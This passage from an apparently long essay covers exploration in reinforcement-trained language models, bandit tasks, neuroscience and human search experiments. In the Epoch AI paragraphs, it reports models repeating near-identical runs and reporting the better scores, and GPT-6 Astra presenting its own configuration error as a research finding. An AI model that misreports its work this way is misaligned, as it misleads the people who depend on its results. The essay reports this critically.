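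Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in 2025 with *ProRL*, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science and logic puzzles. They penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and periodically replaced that copy with the current model so that learning could continue. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Coverage grew most where the starting model was weak, and still narrowed on some maths tasks where it was already strong.

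The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because "new" can mean a new complete solution or a new kind of step. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will complete it 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would not have produced the whole solution in any practical number of attempts. This would count as a new solution under Yue and colleagues' measure, although the model has learned no new kind of step.

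Whether training gets that far depends on having problems the model can sometimes solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. Since the teacher supplied some of the solutions, the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' account of where new methods come from. It also shows that reinforcement learning need not narrow coverage afterwards.

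The models in these experiments are also small by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, which was trained partly by reinforcement learning, has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Language models can therefore reach solutions that nobody had written down. This doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added to what the model could already do after pretraining.

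### Keeping attempts varied

The entropy bonus used in other kinds of reinforcement learning works poorly for language models. Cui and colleagues found that weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, while 0.01 made it grow out of control. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady but didn't improve accuracy over other methods. *What Broke & Why* likewise describes how an agent stops exploring when entropy is too low and produces incoherent output when it is too high.

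A more targeted remedy changes a limit called clipping. GRPO normally stops raising a token's probability in an update once it is 20% above its earlier value. This restrains rare tokens most, since a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while one at 90% could reach 100%. A method called clip-higher raises the limit to 28%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that the upper limit lowers entropy, and finds that the matching lower limit, which restricts how far a probability can fall, raises it.

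Cui and colleagues instead limited updates to the few tokens with the highest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to their probabilities. The table gives their published results for Qwen2.5 models as percentages of problems solved. AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition.

| Method | 7B model, average of seven tests | 32B model, average of seven tests | 32B model, AIME 2024 | 32B model, AIME 2025 |
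|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level at which plain GRPO's entropy plateaued, although it penalised only 0.2% of tokens in the smaller model and 0.02% in the larger one. Clip-higher helped at first but later became unstable. The larger model gained more, perhaps because it had more good alternatives to find. These tests measure average accuracy, so they show that preserving entropy helped the models learn, but not whether it preserved their coverage over hundreds of attempts.

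*Reasoning with Exploration* adds a limited entropy term to each token's advantage, which gives more credit to tokens where the model is uncertain and its reasoning could change direction. Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis instead proposed in 2025 to change what counts as success, so that training rewards a group of attempts if at least one succeeds. Suppose a model can't tell which of two methods a problem needs, and the first works on 60% of problems and the second on the other 40%. Always using the first is best for a single attempt, with a 60% success rate. Choosing at random each time succeeds on only 50% of single attempts, but at least one of eight attempts succeeds 99.6% of the time.

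This reward also shifts training toward hard problems. With eight attempts, a small increase in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, raises the chance of at least one success by 8(1 − p)⁷ times that increase. This factor is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Walder and Karkhanis found that reducing the number of attempts in the reward during training, which is in effect an exploration schedule, could improve success over several attempts and still give strong results on a single attempt.

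*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that evolution strategies achieve broader coverage than GRPO. An evolution strategy explores by varying the model instead of its answers. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights, tests them, and moves the weights towards the copies that score best, so its exploration doesn't depend on the model sampling unlikely tokens.

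### Language models in bandit problems

After training, a model can still explore within a conversation if it sees the results of its earlier choices. Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this in 2024 by describing bandit problems in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models mostly failed to explore enough. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when it reasoned step by step and the researchers gave it a summary of each arm's results.

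In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of weak exploration in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In bandit problems with ten arms and 50 choices, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger models 65%, even with step-by-step reasoning. The models tried hardly any new arms after the first ten choices. Choosing at random would have reached nearly all ten arms.

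The smallest model tended to repeat whichever arm appeared most often in its history, even if its rewards were low. The largest mostly avoided this but stuck with the greedy arm, the best one it had found so far. Although 87% of the models' explanations of the right strategy were correct, the models still usually chose the greedy arm.

Reinforcement learning increased exploration in these models, although it still fell short of the best strategy. The reward differed from that in the studies where entropy fell. Schmied and colleagues credited each choice with all the rewards that followed it in the same game, so a model could be rewarded for trying a new arm through its later choices. In a maths problem with a single answer, an unusual attempt is rewarded only if it is right.

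In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately, and later added OpenAI's GPT-5 models to the tests. To test exploitation, they showed a model past results for five buttons and asked it to pick the one with the best average. GPT-5-mini was right every time, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose the wrong button. Such errors may explain part of the failure in 2024, because a model that misreads its results can't use what it learned by exploring.

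In harder problems, the best button also depended on other information, such as numbers on a screen or objects in a room. GPT-5.2 still did worse than simple linear regression, even when the true relation wasn't linear and the regression was right only 70% of the time. So a developer with plenty of numerical data had little reason to use a language model for this step.

The models were more useful for exploring when the options had meanings. One task was to find a good title for a scientific abstract. No bandit algorithm can test every possible title, but a language model can suggest a short list, and an ordinary bandit algorithm can then learn which suggestion gets the highest reward. This worked much better than methods without a language model, both for titles and for film recommendations. The model's tendencies help here because they rule out many options that aren't worth testing.

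### Discovery games and research

In the game Little Alchemy 2, players combine elements to make new ones, starting with air, earth, fire and water. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) found that most of the language models they tested discovered fewer elements than people did. The exception was OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. The other models mainly tried combinations whose results were uncertain. People also considered empowerment, or how many further combinations a new element would make possible.

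The researchers found signals of uncertainty in the models' early layers and signals of empowerment only in later ones, and argued that the models settle on a choice before empowerment can influence it. The order of the signals fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Testing it would require altering the signals and seeing whether the choices change.

Results from 2025 are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A general inability to explore therefore can't explain the weaknesses such models still have.

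Models still have weaknesses in research, where good ideas are harder to recognise. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without extended reasoning kept producing similar ideas. Reasoning models produced more varied ideas, but no model proposed without prompting that an effect might not exist.

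The research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best result achieved 15% of the improvement from a method human researchers had recently published, after allowing for training time. When they made little progress, both models repeated nearly identical runs and reported the better scores. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Repeating runs produced higher scores here without a better method, though it can look like exploration in a log.

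Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. In the previous month's round, for example, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs in its pilot experiment couldn't return an answer. It presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing, when a second attempt with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake.

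The models can explore an unfamiliar game, so they may stop early in research because they lack feedback. In a game they can see that they haven't won yet, but in research they get no similar sign that a plausible first report isn't good enough. The November tests also found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

### Search organised outside the model

Running more agents doesn't necessarily widen the search. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. The agents were good at finding errors when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) also reports that their work was less novel than human research. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models,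 so many probably had the same habits.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, puts the job of keeping the search varied in a separate program. People supply a starting program and a way to score it automatically. The system then works in a loop:

1. It picks earlier programs from an archive that keeps both high-scoring and unusual ones.
2. It shows them to a language model, which proposes changes.
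3. It runs and scores the new programs.
4. It adds promising ones to the archive, where they can serve as starting points later.

As in Go-Explore, the archive lets the search return to a promising idea after many failures elsewhere. The language model doesn't have to remember that idea or decide when to abandon the current one. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

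The automatic score makes this possible, because the search can use it to reject thousands of bad proposals with little effort and keep a small improvement that a person might overlook. But the search is limited to questions for which someone can write such a score. A program can easily count multiplications, for example, but can't reliably score whether a research question is worth asking.

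## Whether one mechanism controls search across tasks

Go-Explore and AlphaEvolve search in similar ways, but different teams built them from different parts. A brain could also use separate mechanisms for similar searches. Hills and colleagues propose that search in space and search in the mind share inherited neural mechanisms, but supporting this requires evidence beyond the similarity between the two kinds of search.

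### Dopamine, from worms to people

The clearest experimental evidence comes from *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. When it runs out of food, it first searches near its last meal, a strategy called area-restricted search. In 2004, Thomas Hills, Penelope Brockie and Andres Maricq destroyed the worm's dopamine-releasing nerve cells, and this local search disappeared. Giving worms dopamine restored the search in those with defective dopamine signals, but not in mutants with faulty signalling by glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to excite one another. The researchers proposed that food triggers dopamine release, which changes how glutamate acts on the cells that control turning.

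This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the worms' chemistry and the worms then searched differently. But the worms searched by moving, so the result can't show how people search their memories.

*The Central Executive as a Search Process* (Hills, Todd and Goldstone, 2010) connects foraging and the control of attention through dopamine, which adjusts glutamate signals in the circuits for foraging and feeding in species from worms to mammals. Dopamine also affects how well people hold on to a goal and ignore distractions. Hills had proposed in 2006 that a mechanism for finding food later took on the control of attention. If worms and people inherited this mechanism from a common ancestor, it must be some 600 million years old.

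The use of dopamine in search by different species is weak evidence that they inherited a search mechanism from a common ancestor. Dopamine also helps control movement and learning, so species may have inherited it for those purposes and begun to use it for search independently. Similar circuits would be better evidence. In *Search in External and Internal Spaces*, Hills, Todd and Goldstone (2008) point to a similarity between circuits in the basal ganglia and a circuit proposed for foraging in invertebrates. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions.

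Even if search in different tasks evolved from one mechanism, people may have several search mechanisms today. Arms and legs, for example, develop with many of the same genes, but people can move them separately. In 2010, Hills and colleagues wrote that evolution may have copied the old mechanism into several independent systems, kept one for all tasks, or done both.

Researchers also disagree about what dopamine does. In 2008, Hills and colleagues associated higher dopamine levels with exploitation and lower levels with exploration or inattention. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (Wang, Lak and colleagues, 2024) proposes that brief dopamine signals make animals explore.

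Their model has two pathways through the basal ganglia. One promotes an action, and its strength, G, grows mainly after better-than-expected rewards. The other holds the action back, and its strength, N, grows mainly after worse-than-expected rewards. Half the difference between G and N tracks the action's average reward, Q, and half their sum tracks how much its rewards vary, S. Dopamine, D, strengthens the first pathway and weakens the second, so the action's value when the animal chooses is, apart from noise,

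(1 + λD)G/2 − (1 − λD)N/2 = Q + λDS,

where λ is the strength of dopamine's effect. Suppose two options both average 50 points with a spread of 8, and λ is 1. If a new option triggers a dopamine signal of 1 and a familiar one a signal of 0.1, their values are 58 and 50.8. The extra 8 points work like the uncertainty bonus in a bandit algorithm, and they shrink as the option becomes familiar. Wang and colleagues compared the signals their model needs with recordings from dopamine cells. They also fitted the model to people's choices in a bandit task, with results broadly similar to those of more abstract models.

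Both accounts could be right if brief bursts of dopamine and its steady background level have different effects, but they still disagree about the background level. In the 2010 account, bursts let new information into working memory, while a high background level keeps attention where it is. In the 2024 model, a high background level draws an animal towards options with variable rewards, so someone who has settled on an option with steady rewards should become more likely to leave it for a variable one.

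A drug trial from 2020 fits the older view better. Karima Chakroun and colleagues gave 31 men L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and they showed less directed exploration in a bandit task with drifting payoffs. But the drug acts throughout the brain and may change both the background level of dopamine and its bursts, so the trial can't show which mattered.

### Noradrenaline and the cortex

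Noradrenaline is another candidate for a mechanism that controls search across tasks. It comes largely from the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem. These cells reach most of the cortex, so they could affect many kinds of search at once. In 2005, Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen proposed that they work in two modes. While a task is going well, the cells fire in short bursts at important moments, which helps the animal concentrate. When rewards fall, their background activity rises. The animal then responds more readily to other things, which makes it more likely to try something new.

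In 2017, Christopher Warren and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving 22 people atomoxetine, a drug that raises noradrenaline levels. As they had predicted, the drug affected random exploration and had no detectable effect on directed exploration, but it reduced random exploration instead of increasing it. The drug may have strengthened the bursts more than the background activity. Until researchers can measure the two separately in people, either result would fit the theory.

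In the 2006 brain-scanning experiment with four drifting options, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues counted a choice as exploratory if their model rated another option higher. Frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, was more active during these choices. *Meta-Analysis Reveals That Explore-Exploit Decisions are Dissociable by Activation* combines many scanning studies and finds that activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex also differs between exploring and exploiting. These three regions respond to many other demanding tasks too, so their activity may reflect the difficulty of passing up the best-looking option rather than a process specific to search.

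Suppressing a brain region can test whether it is necessary for a behavior, which a scan cannot do. In 2017, Wojciech Zajkowski, Małgorzata Kossut and Robert Wilson used magnetic pulses to suppress the right frontopolar cortex before people played the Horizon Task. This reduced directed exploration but not random exploration. The two kinds of exploration therefore seem to depend on partly different processes, even within one task.

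None of these experiments changed one brain system and then measured search in both space and memory. A much more direct test would give the same people a drug or a placebo, then have them look for hidden objects and name animals. If a single mechanism controls persistence, the drug should make people stay longer in both tasks or leave sooner in both.

### Priming one search with another

Hills, Todd and Goldstone looked for a shared mechanism by testing whether one kind of search affects another. In their 2008 experiment, 41 students first did a word puzzle like the one Andreas Wilke and colleagues used. The students made words from sets of letters, such as "slap" and "plum" from SULMPA, and had to wait 15 seconds whenever they chose to move to a new set.

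The students then spent five two-minute rounds steering an icon around a blank field to find about 3,100 hidden pixels. For 19 students the pixels lay in four large patches, and for the other 22 in 624 tiny ones. Finally, they returned to the word puzzle and worked until they had found 30 words.

In the first puzzle, students had spent an average of 86 seconds on each set. Those who then searched for clustered pixels stayed 17 seconds longer than before, and those who searched for scattered pixels left 16 seconds sooner. The clustered group also waited longer after their last word before giving up, 21 seconds compared with 14. Hills and colleagues checked whether this group persisted longer because it had found more than twice as many pixels or pressed more keys, but neither number predicted how long students stayed.

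The difference in time per letter set was large, at 0.83 standard deviations, but with only 41 people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.5. The 2010 experiment was a useful check because it had 67 students and put the letter sets in random order. The clustered group spent 85.6 seconds on each set and the scattered group 70.0, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The same team ran both experiments at the same university, so a large independent replication would be valuable.

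Some of the difference in 2010 may come from working speed. The clustered group took 17.3 seconds per word and the scattered group took 15.0. Words get harder to find the longer someone stays with a set, so longer stays may have caused the slower pace. But if the clustered students simply worked more slowly, they would have stayed longer on each set even if they left after the same number of words.

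The researchers also measured how similar each word was to the one before by counting shared pairs of neighbouring letters. "Boat" and "bolt" share three of five pairs if the start and end of the word count as letters. Similarity averaged 0.35 in the clustered group and 0.39 in the scattered group. Hills and colleagues interpret this as priming at a second level. However, they had considered three versions of their theory, one predicting higher similarity, one lower similarity and one no difference, so the result helps choose between the versions but is weak evidence for the idea they share.

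In another experiment in the 2010 paper, the pixels were visible from the start, so students only had to collect them. The two groups' movements differed even more than when the pixels were hidden, but the time they later spent on letter sets did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that priming requires actual search. With only 41 students, however, this experiment would miss an effect of 0.6 standard deviations more than half the time. The result makes it less likely that repeated movements caused the priming, but doesn't rule it out.

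Priming shows that something carries over from one task to the next, but what carries over may be an ordinary belief. A student who has just found pixels in clumps may decide that persistence works in this experiment, and so persist in the word puzzle. Hills and colleagues themselves attribute the effect to expectations about the environment. They would also have counted the opposite result, in which focused search led to wider search afterwards, as evidence of a connection between the tasks.

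### Do the same people explore in every task?

In the 2008 experiment, students who covered more of the field also left letter sets sooner. After controlling for the type of field they had searched, the link was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.33, but with 41 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.6. If people differ in a general tendency to explore, similar correlations should appear in other pairs of tasks.

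von Helversen, Mata and colleagues (2018), in *Foraging, exploration, or search?*, tested 261 people on three tasks, with two versions of each. *Self-guided transitions and creative idea search* describes how they measured exploration: by how many ponds people visited while fishing, how often they switched options in a bandit task, and what share of job applicants they considered before accepting one. People who explored more in one version of a task also tended to do so in the other version. But a model with a single tendency behind all three tasks did not fit, and a separate tendency for each task worked best. People who explored more in the bandit task even tended to consider fewer applicants.

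The largest test is by Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*. They specified their analysis in advance and gave 678 people five tasks:

- a bandit task
- an "alien game", in which players search among combinations of features
- a task in which people open boxes until they decide to stop
- free sampling from options before a final choice
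- the observe-or-bet task

The bandit task and the alien game each had two measures of exploration, so there were 19 comparisons between measures from different tasks. Only two correlations, 0.17 and 0.23, were statistically significant, and both were between the alien game and the bandit task. For 13 of the others, the researchers could conclude that the correlation was below 0.2. The remaining four were inconclusive.

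In both free sampling and observe-or-bet tasks, people must decide how long to look before they act. An earlier study with 56 people had found a correlation of −0.33 between the two tasks, and a pilot study by Anvari and colleagues with 38 people had found 0.44. With 678 people, the correlation was reliably below 0.2. Small samples can produce a large correlation in either direction when the true one is close to zero.

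When 254 of the participants repeated the tasks a month later, each measure's correlation with its earlier value was between 0.44 and 0.69. People's approach to each task was therefore fairly stable, but it predicted little about their approach to the other tasks. Their questionnaire answers about their own exploring predicted no better.

In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) compared more similar tasks. They tested 236 people on three bandit tasks: the Horizon Task, a two-armed bandit in which payoffs sometimes drifted, and a four-armed bandit in which they always drifted. Directed exploration correlated at 0.39 between the two drifting bandits, but at only 0.12 and 0.17 between these and the Horizon Task. A simpler measure, how often people switched options, was more consistent across tasks, with correlations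 of 0.36 to 0.49.

### Unreliable measures or separate mechanisms

Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. If r is the true correlation between two tendencies, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Reliability is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for pure noise. Witte and colleagues estimated it by retesting 175 people after six weeks. For directed exploration, it was about 0.51 in each of the drifting bandits and 0.30 in the Horizon Task. Applying the formula to both studies gives these results.

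| Tasks compared | Observed correlation | Highest correlation possible with these reliabilities | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drifting bandits, directed exploration (Witte and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Horizon Task and each drifting bandit, directed exploration (Witte and colleagues) | 0.12 and 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Alien game and bandit (Anvari and colleagues) | 0.17 and 0.23 | about 0.56 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
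| Free sampling and observe-or-bet (Anvari and colleagues) | below 0.2 | 0.50 | below 0.4 |

Unreliable measures can thus explain much of the weak correlation between the two drifting bandits, but not why free sampling was so weakly correlated with observe-or-bet. The correction may even be too large, because retests count any real change over the month as error, although people did the different tasks at about the same time. Reliability based on consistency within a single session is higher, at 0.90 for free sampling and 0.72 for observe-or-bet, which puts the corrected correlation between them below 0.25.

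The Horizon Task measures exploration as the difference between a person's scores in long and short games, and this difference can be unreliable even when both scores are fairly reliable. Suppose each score has a reliability of 0.7 and the two correlate at 0.6. Subtracting one from the other removes most of the stable differences between people but keeps the measurement error in both scores, so the difference has a reliability of only (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. People also had little to gain from exploring in this version of the task, because trying the less familiar machine in a long game never changed which machine looked better.

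To get more stable measures, Witte and colleagues simplified their models and used only the long games of the Horizon Task. They found a tendency common to all three bandit tasks, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.78 between the two sessions. They call it value-guided exploration, but people with high scores more consistently pick the option with the higher estimated reward, which is close to what other researchers call exploitation. The scores also correlated at 0.37 with working memory, so part of what carries over may be the ability to keep track of results. The corresponding measure of directed exploration came mostly from the four-armed bandit, where people on average avoided uncertain options.

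Correlations between people test for a shared mechanism only indirectly, because everyone might use the same mechanism in two tasks but understand the tasks differently or care about them to different degrees. If a shared setting accounted for a fifth of the stable differences between people in each task, the true correlation would be 0.2. If each task's measure had a reliability of 0.5, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of only 0.1. Anvari and colleagues made 55 comparisons, including questionnaires, and used a strict threshold to avoid false positives, so even with 678 people a correlation had to reach about 0.12 to count as significant. Their results make a strong general tendency to explore very unlikely in these tasks, but a weak one could still exist.

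Laboratory tasks may also miss influences that make people consistent in how much they explore in daily life. Someone who travels a lot, for example, has more chances to try new food and make new friends. They might explore more in many areas even if a separate mechanism controlled each kind of choice.

Charley Wu and colleagues came closer to separating the form of a task from its content. Anvari and colleagues report that Wu's team gave people two searches with the same reward structure and number of choices, one for rewards on a grid and the other for rewards among patterns with different features. The same model described behaviour in both tasks. People's random exploration in one task had a rank correlation of 0.43 with their random exploration in the other, but for directed exploration the correlation was only 0.18. How much people seek information may therefore depend on what they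 are searching through, even when the best strategy is the same.

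## Which findings carry over between settings

How much someone explores in one task predicts little about how much they explore in another. A result about search can still be useful outside its original setting, but how far to trust it there depends on whether it is a theorem, a model or an analogy.

A theorem holds wherever its assumptions hold, so applying it to a new setting only requires checking them. The marginal value theorem applies to both trawlers and starlings if they visit patches that deplete and lose time travelling between them. A model of how particular searchers behave needs a fresh test in each setting. For example, a model that assumes people add a bonus to the value of uncertain options may fit students choosing between slot machines but not shoppers. An analogy only suggests what to test. Hills and colleagues turned the comparison between memory and foraging into a testable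 model, and Giron and colleagues did the same for the comparison between growing up and annealing.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A search rule can therefore be better than its rivals only on some kinds of problem, and it may lose its advantage on others.

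### Six features to compare

| Feature | Why a mismatch matters |
|---|---|
| Who pays for exploring | A forager pays for its own mistakes. In a clinical trial, today's patients bear a risk that mostly benefits later ones, so maximising total cures may ask too much of them. |
| Whether the horizon is known | A test of preset length makes sense only if enough choices will follow it. |
| Whether options deplete | If they do, the searcher has to keep leaving good options. If they don't, leaving the best one loses reward. |
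| Whether payoffs change | With fixed payoffs, the searcher can drop a poor option for good. Otherwise it may need to check again. |
| Whether one option is informative about another | If it is, the searcher can judge options it has never tried. If not, it has to try each one. |
| Whether total reward or one final choice counts | A rule that avoids poor options earns more along the way but learns less about them, which can make the final choice worse. |

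The theorem can also apply to software testing. Suppose a team looks for bugs in one program after another, and each program has 90 bugs. The team finds half of them in 10 hours and the rest more and more slowly, as with the berries earlier, and needs 40 hours to prepare for the next program. By the formula for the berry bushes, the best time to spend testing each program is √(10 × 40) = 20 hours. By then the team has found 60 bugs and is finding one an hour, which is also its average over the whole 60-hour cycle. The theorem applies because each program yields less as the testers search it, moving on takes time, similar programs are always available, and the goal is to find as many bugs as possible in total. The testers shouldn't use this rule if one missed bug could crash a plane, because the total would then be the wrong goal.

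Suppose a shop applies the same rule to its web pages and drops a page when its click rate falls to the average. Page B gets clicks from 10% of visitors and doesn't wear out. Once the shop has shown only B for a while, B's rate is the average, so the shop should always be on the point of leaving. Because it would estimate the current rate from recent visitors, chance would decide when it left. There is a 12% chance that none of the next 20 visitors will click, even if B is as good as ever. A bird that leaves a half-eaten bush gains a full one, but a shop that leaves B gains only information about page A. The rule has no term for the value of that information, so it treats page A the same whether ten people have seen it or ten thousand.

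Models can fail to transfer for similar reasons. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes a task in which participants got reward feedback only at the end of each round. They sometimes sought uncertain options and sometimes avoided them, and a bandit model with a fixed bonus for uncertainty can't describe both behaviors.

### Artificial agents in patches

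In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) used an existing learning algorithm to train 12 agents on a task from ecology, three at each of four discount rates. The agents moved around a simulated flat world with two patches. Each step in a patch earned about 1% less than the one before, and entering one patch refilled the other. The researchers also varied the distance between the patches.

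The agents learned from rewards alone, with no rule for when to leave a patch. On average they left after 122 steps and then travelled for 58. They stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra metre between patches, which is the direction the marginal value theorem predicts. They also overstayed by about 16 steps.

Wispinski and colleagues then had to change the benchmark, because the theorem weights rewards equally whenever they come, whereas the training gave later rewards less weight. If a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay, one that is 58 steps away is worth 56% as much as an immediate one, so staying longer makes sense. After this correction, the agents on average left 0.9 steps later than the best time. With only 12 agents, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 steps too early to 7 too late.

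Each patch's colour showed the agents its current rate of reward, so unlike many animals, they didn't have to work out how quickly it was running down. Discounting explains the agents' overstaying better than it explains people's. Wispinski and colleagues point out that people gathering wild mushrooms leave patches at about the time the theorem predicts if there is no discounting.

The researchers also examined activity inside the agents' networks. In one agent, the activity of some units rose during a visit, and rose faster before early departures. Benjamin Hayden and colleagues had found the same pattern in the brain cells of foraging monkeys. When patches were further apart, activity in the monkeys' cells rose more slowly and had to rise further before the animal left. In the agent, only the amount it had to rise clearly changed, so similar behaviour can come from somewhat different mechanisms.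 The agents may also have been more alike than animals are. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether randomness alone can consistently produce differences between agents as large as those between animals.

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) argue in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that efficient patch-leaving depends on predicting what will happen next. They compared DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns a model of its world and trains inside it, with PPO and R2D2, which have no such model. Under the theorem, the best stay was about 24 steps when the patches were 3 squares apart and 40 when they were 9 apart. DreamerV2 came close to the best stay at all four distances tested, usually staying a little too long. R2D2 learned nothing useful, and PPO stayed much too long, with its longest stays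 at the shortest distance, where it should have left soonest.

These results don't show that an agent needs a world model. Fonseca and colleagues didn't tune any of the algorithms, trained each one only three times, and ran PPO without an entropy bonus. Wispinski and colleagues' agents learned to leave at sensible times without a world model. They trained for 120 million steps, compared with 1.5 million in Fonseca and colleagues' study, so a world model may only speed up learning.

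### Searching among many similar options

Psychologists have also borrowed from machine learning. In most bandit experiments, people can try every option, but they can't when there are 121 options and they have only 20 choices. *Guided by generalization and uncertainty* (Wu, 2019) describes three experiments with 241 people, first published in 2018. Participants played games like the one Giron and colleagues later used, in which neighbouring tiles give similar rewards. The first experiment had a row of 30 tiles, and the other two had a grid of 121. The rewards in the third were based on real crop yields.

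Wu and his co-authors modelled people's choices with a method that engineers use in robotics, among other fields. It has two parts:

1. Gaussian process regression estimates the reward of every tile, and how uncertain that estimate is, from the tiles already open. It assumes that the rewards of two tiles at distance d have a correlation of exp(−d²/(2λ²)). If λ is 1, the correlation is 0.61 for neighbours, 0.14 for tiles two apart and 0.01 for tiles three apart.
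2. An upper confidence bound rule adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate, and the size of the bonus can differ from person to person.

To fit human choices, the researchers had to add randomness and, on the grids, a preference for tiles near the last click. The model then best described 61 of 80 people in the second experiment and 48 of 80 in the third. But on the crop fields, it predicted choices hardly better on average than a model that learned about each tile separately and had the same preference for nearby tiles. Part of the success therefore came from this preference, which was not in the borrowed method. The simulations are better evidence that people generalise, because simulated players that learned about each tile separately improved much more slowly than people did.

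People seemed to generalise too little. In the first experiment, the true λ was 2 in smooth environments and 1 in rough ones, but the typical estimate from people's choices was 0.5 in both. They behaved as if neighbouring tiles had a correlation of 0.14, when it was 0.88 in smooth environments and 0.61 in rough ones. In simulations, assuming too little similarity usually did less harm than assuming too much, and sometimes worked better than using the true λ.

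Goetmaeckers, Wu and colleagues, in *Environment-sensitive generalization and exploration strategies*, tested the model again with 274 people and a much larger contrast, a λ of 16 in smooth environments and 2 in rough ones. This time people did generalise further in the smooth environments. They also chose more randomly there, but the value they placed on uncertainty did not detectably change. The model again needed a preference for nearby tiles. Its general form carried over, but a person's λ measured in one environment would not have applied in the other.

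Researchers have since applied the model to abstract, social and network-like choices, and to patients. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson’s increases directed but not random exploration* uses it to separate the two kinds of exploration, and its result is consistent with the L-dopa trial described earlier.

The good fit doesn't show that people calculate an average and an uncertainty for each of 121 tiles, since a simpler habit could produce similar clicks. The experiments also don't show how people would search if tiles ran out, because the rewards never depleted, or how they would search if only a final choice counted. Some participants earned their bonus from the best single tile they found and others from their average reward, but the first group did no better at finding a high reward.

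### Ordering dinner

In 2019, Eric Schulz and colleagues took this approach outside the laboratory by analysing about 1.6 million orders from some 195,000 customers of a food-delivery service. Each restaurant was an option, and the customer's rating of the order was the reward. Restaurants have no positions on a grid, so the model used features such as price to measure their similarity. Customers seemed to favour restaurants they were uncertain about and to use their experience of one restaurant to judge others like it.

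This is a much harder test than another game with tiles, because customers spent their own money on meals they wanted to eat. But nobody controlled what they saw or why they switched. The app may have put some restaurants at the top of the screen, and a friend may have recommended others. Someone who had curry last night may also want pizza tonight, even if the curry house is still their favourite. Its appeal drops for a day or two and then recovers, as food does in a depleted patch, and a model with fixed rewards could misclassify the switch as exploration.

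### Strategies that computers find

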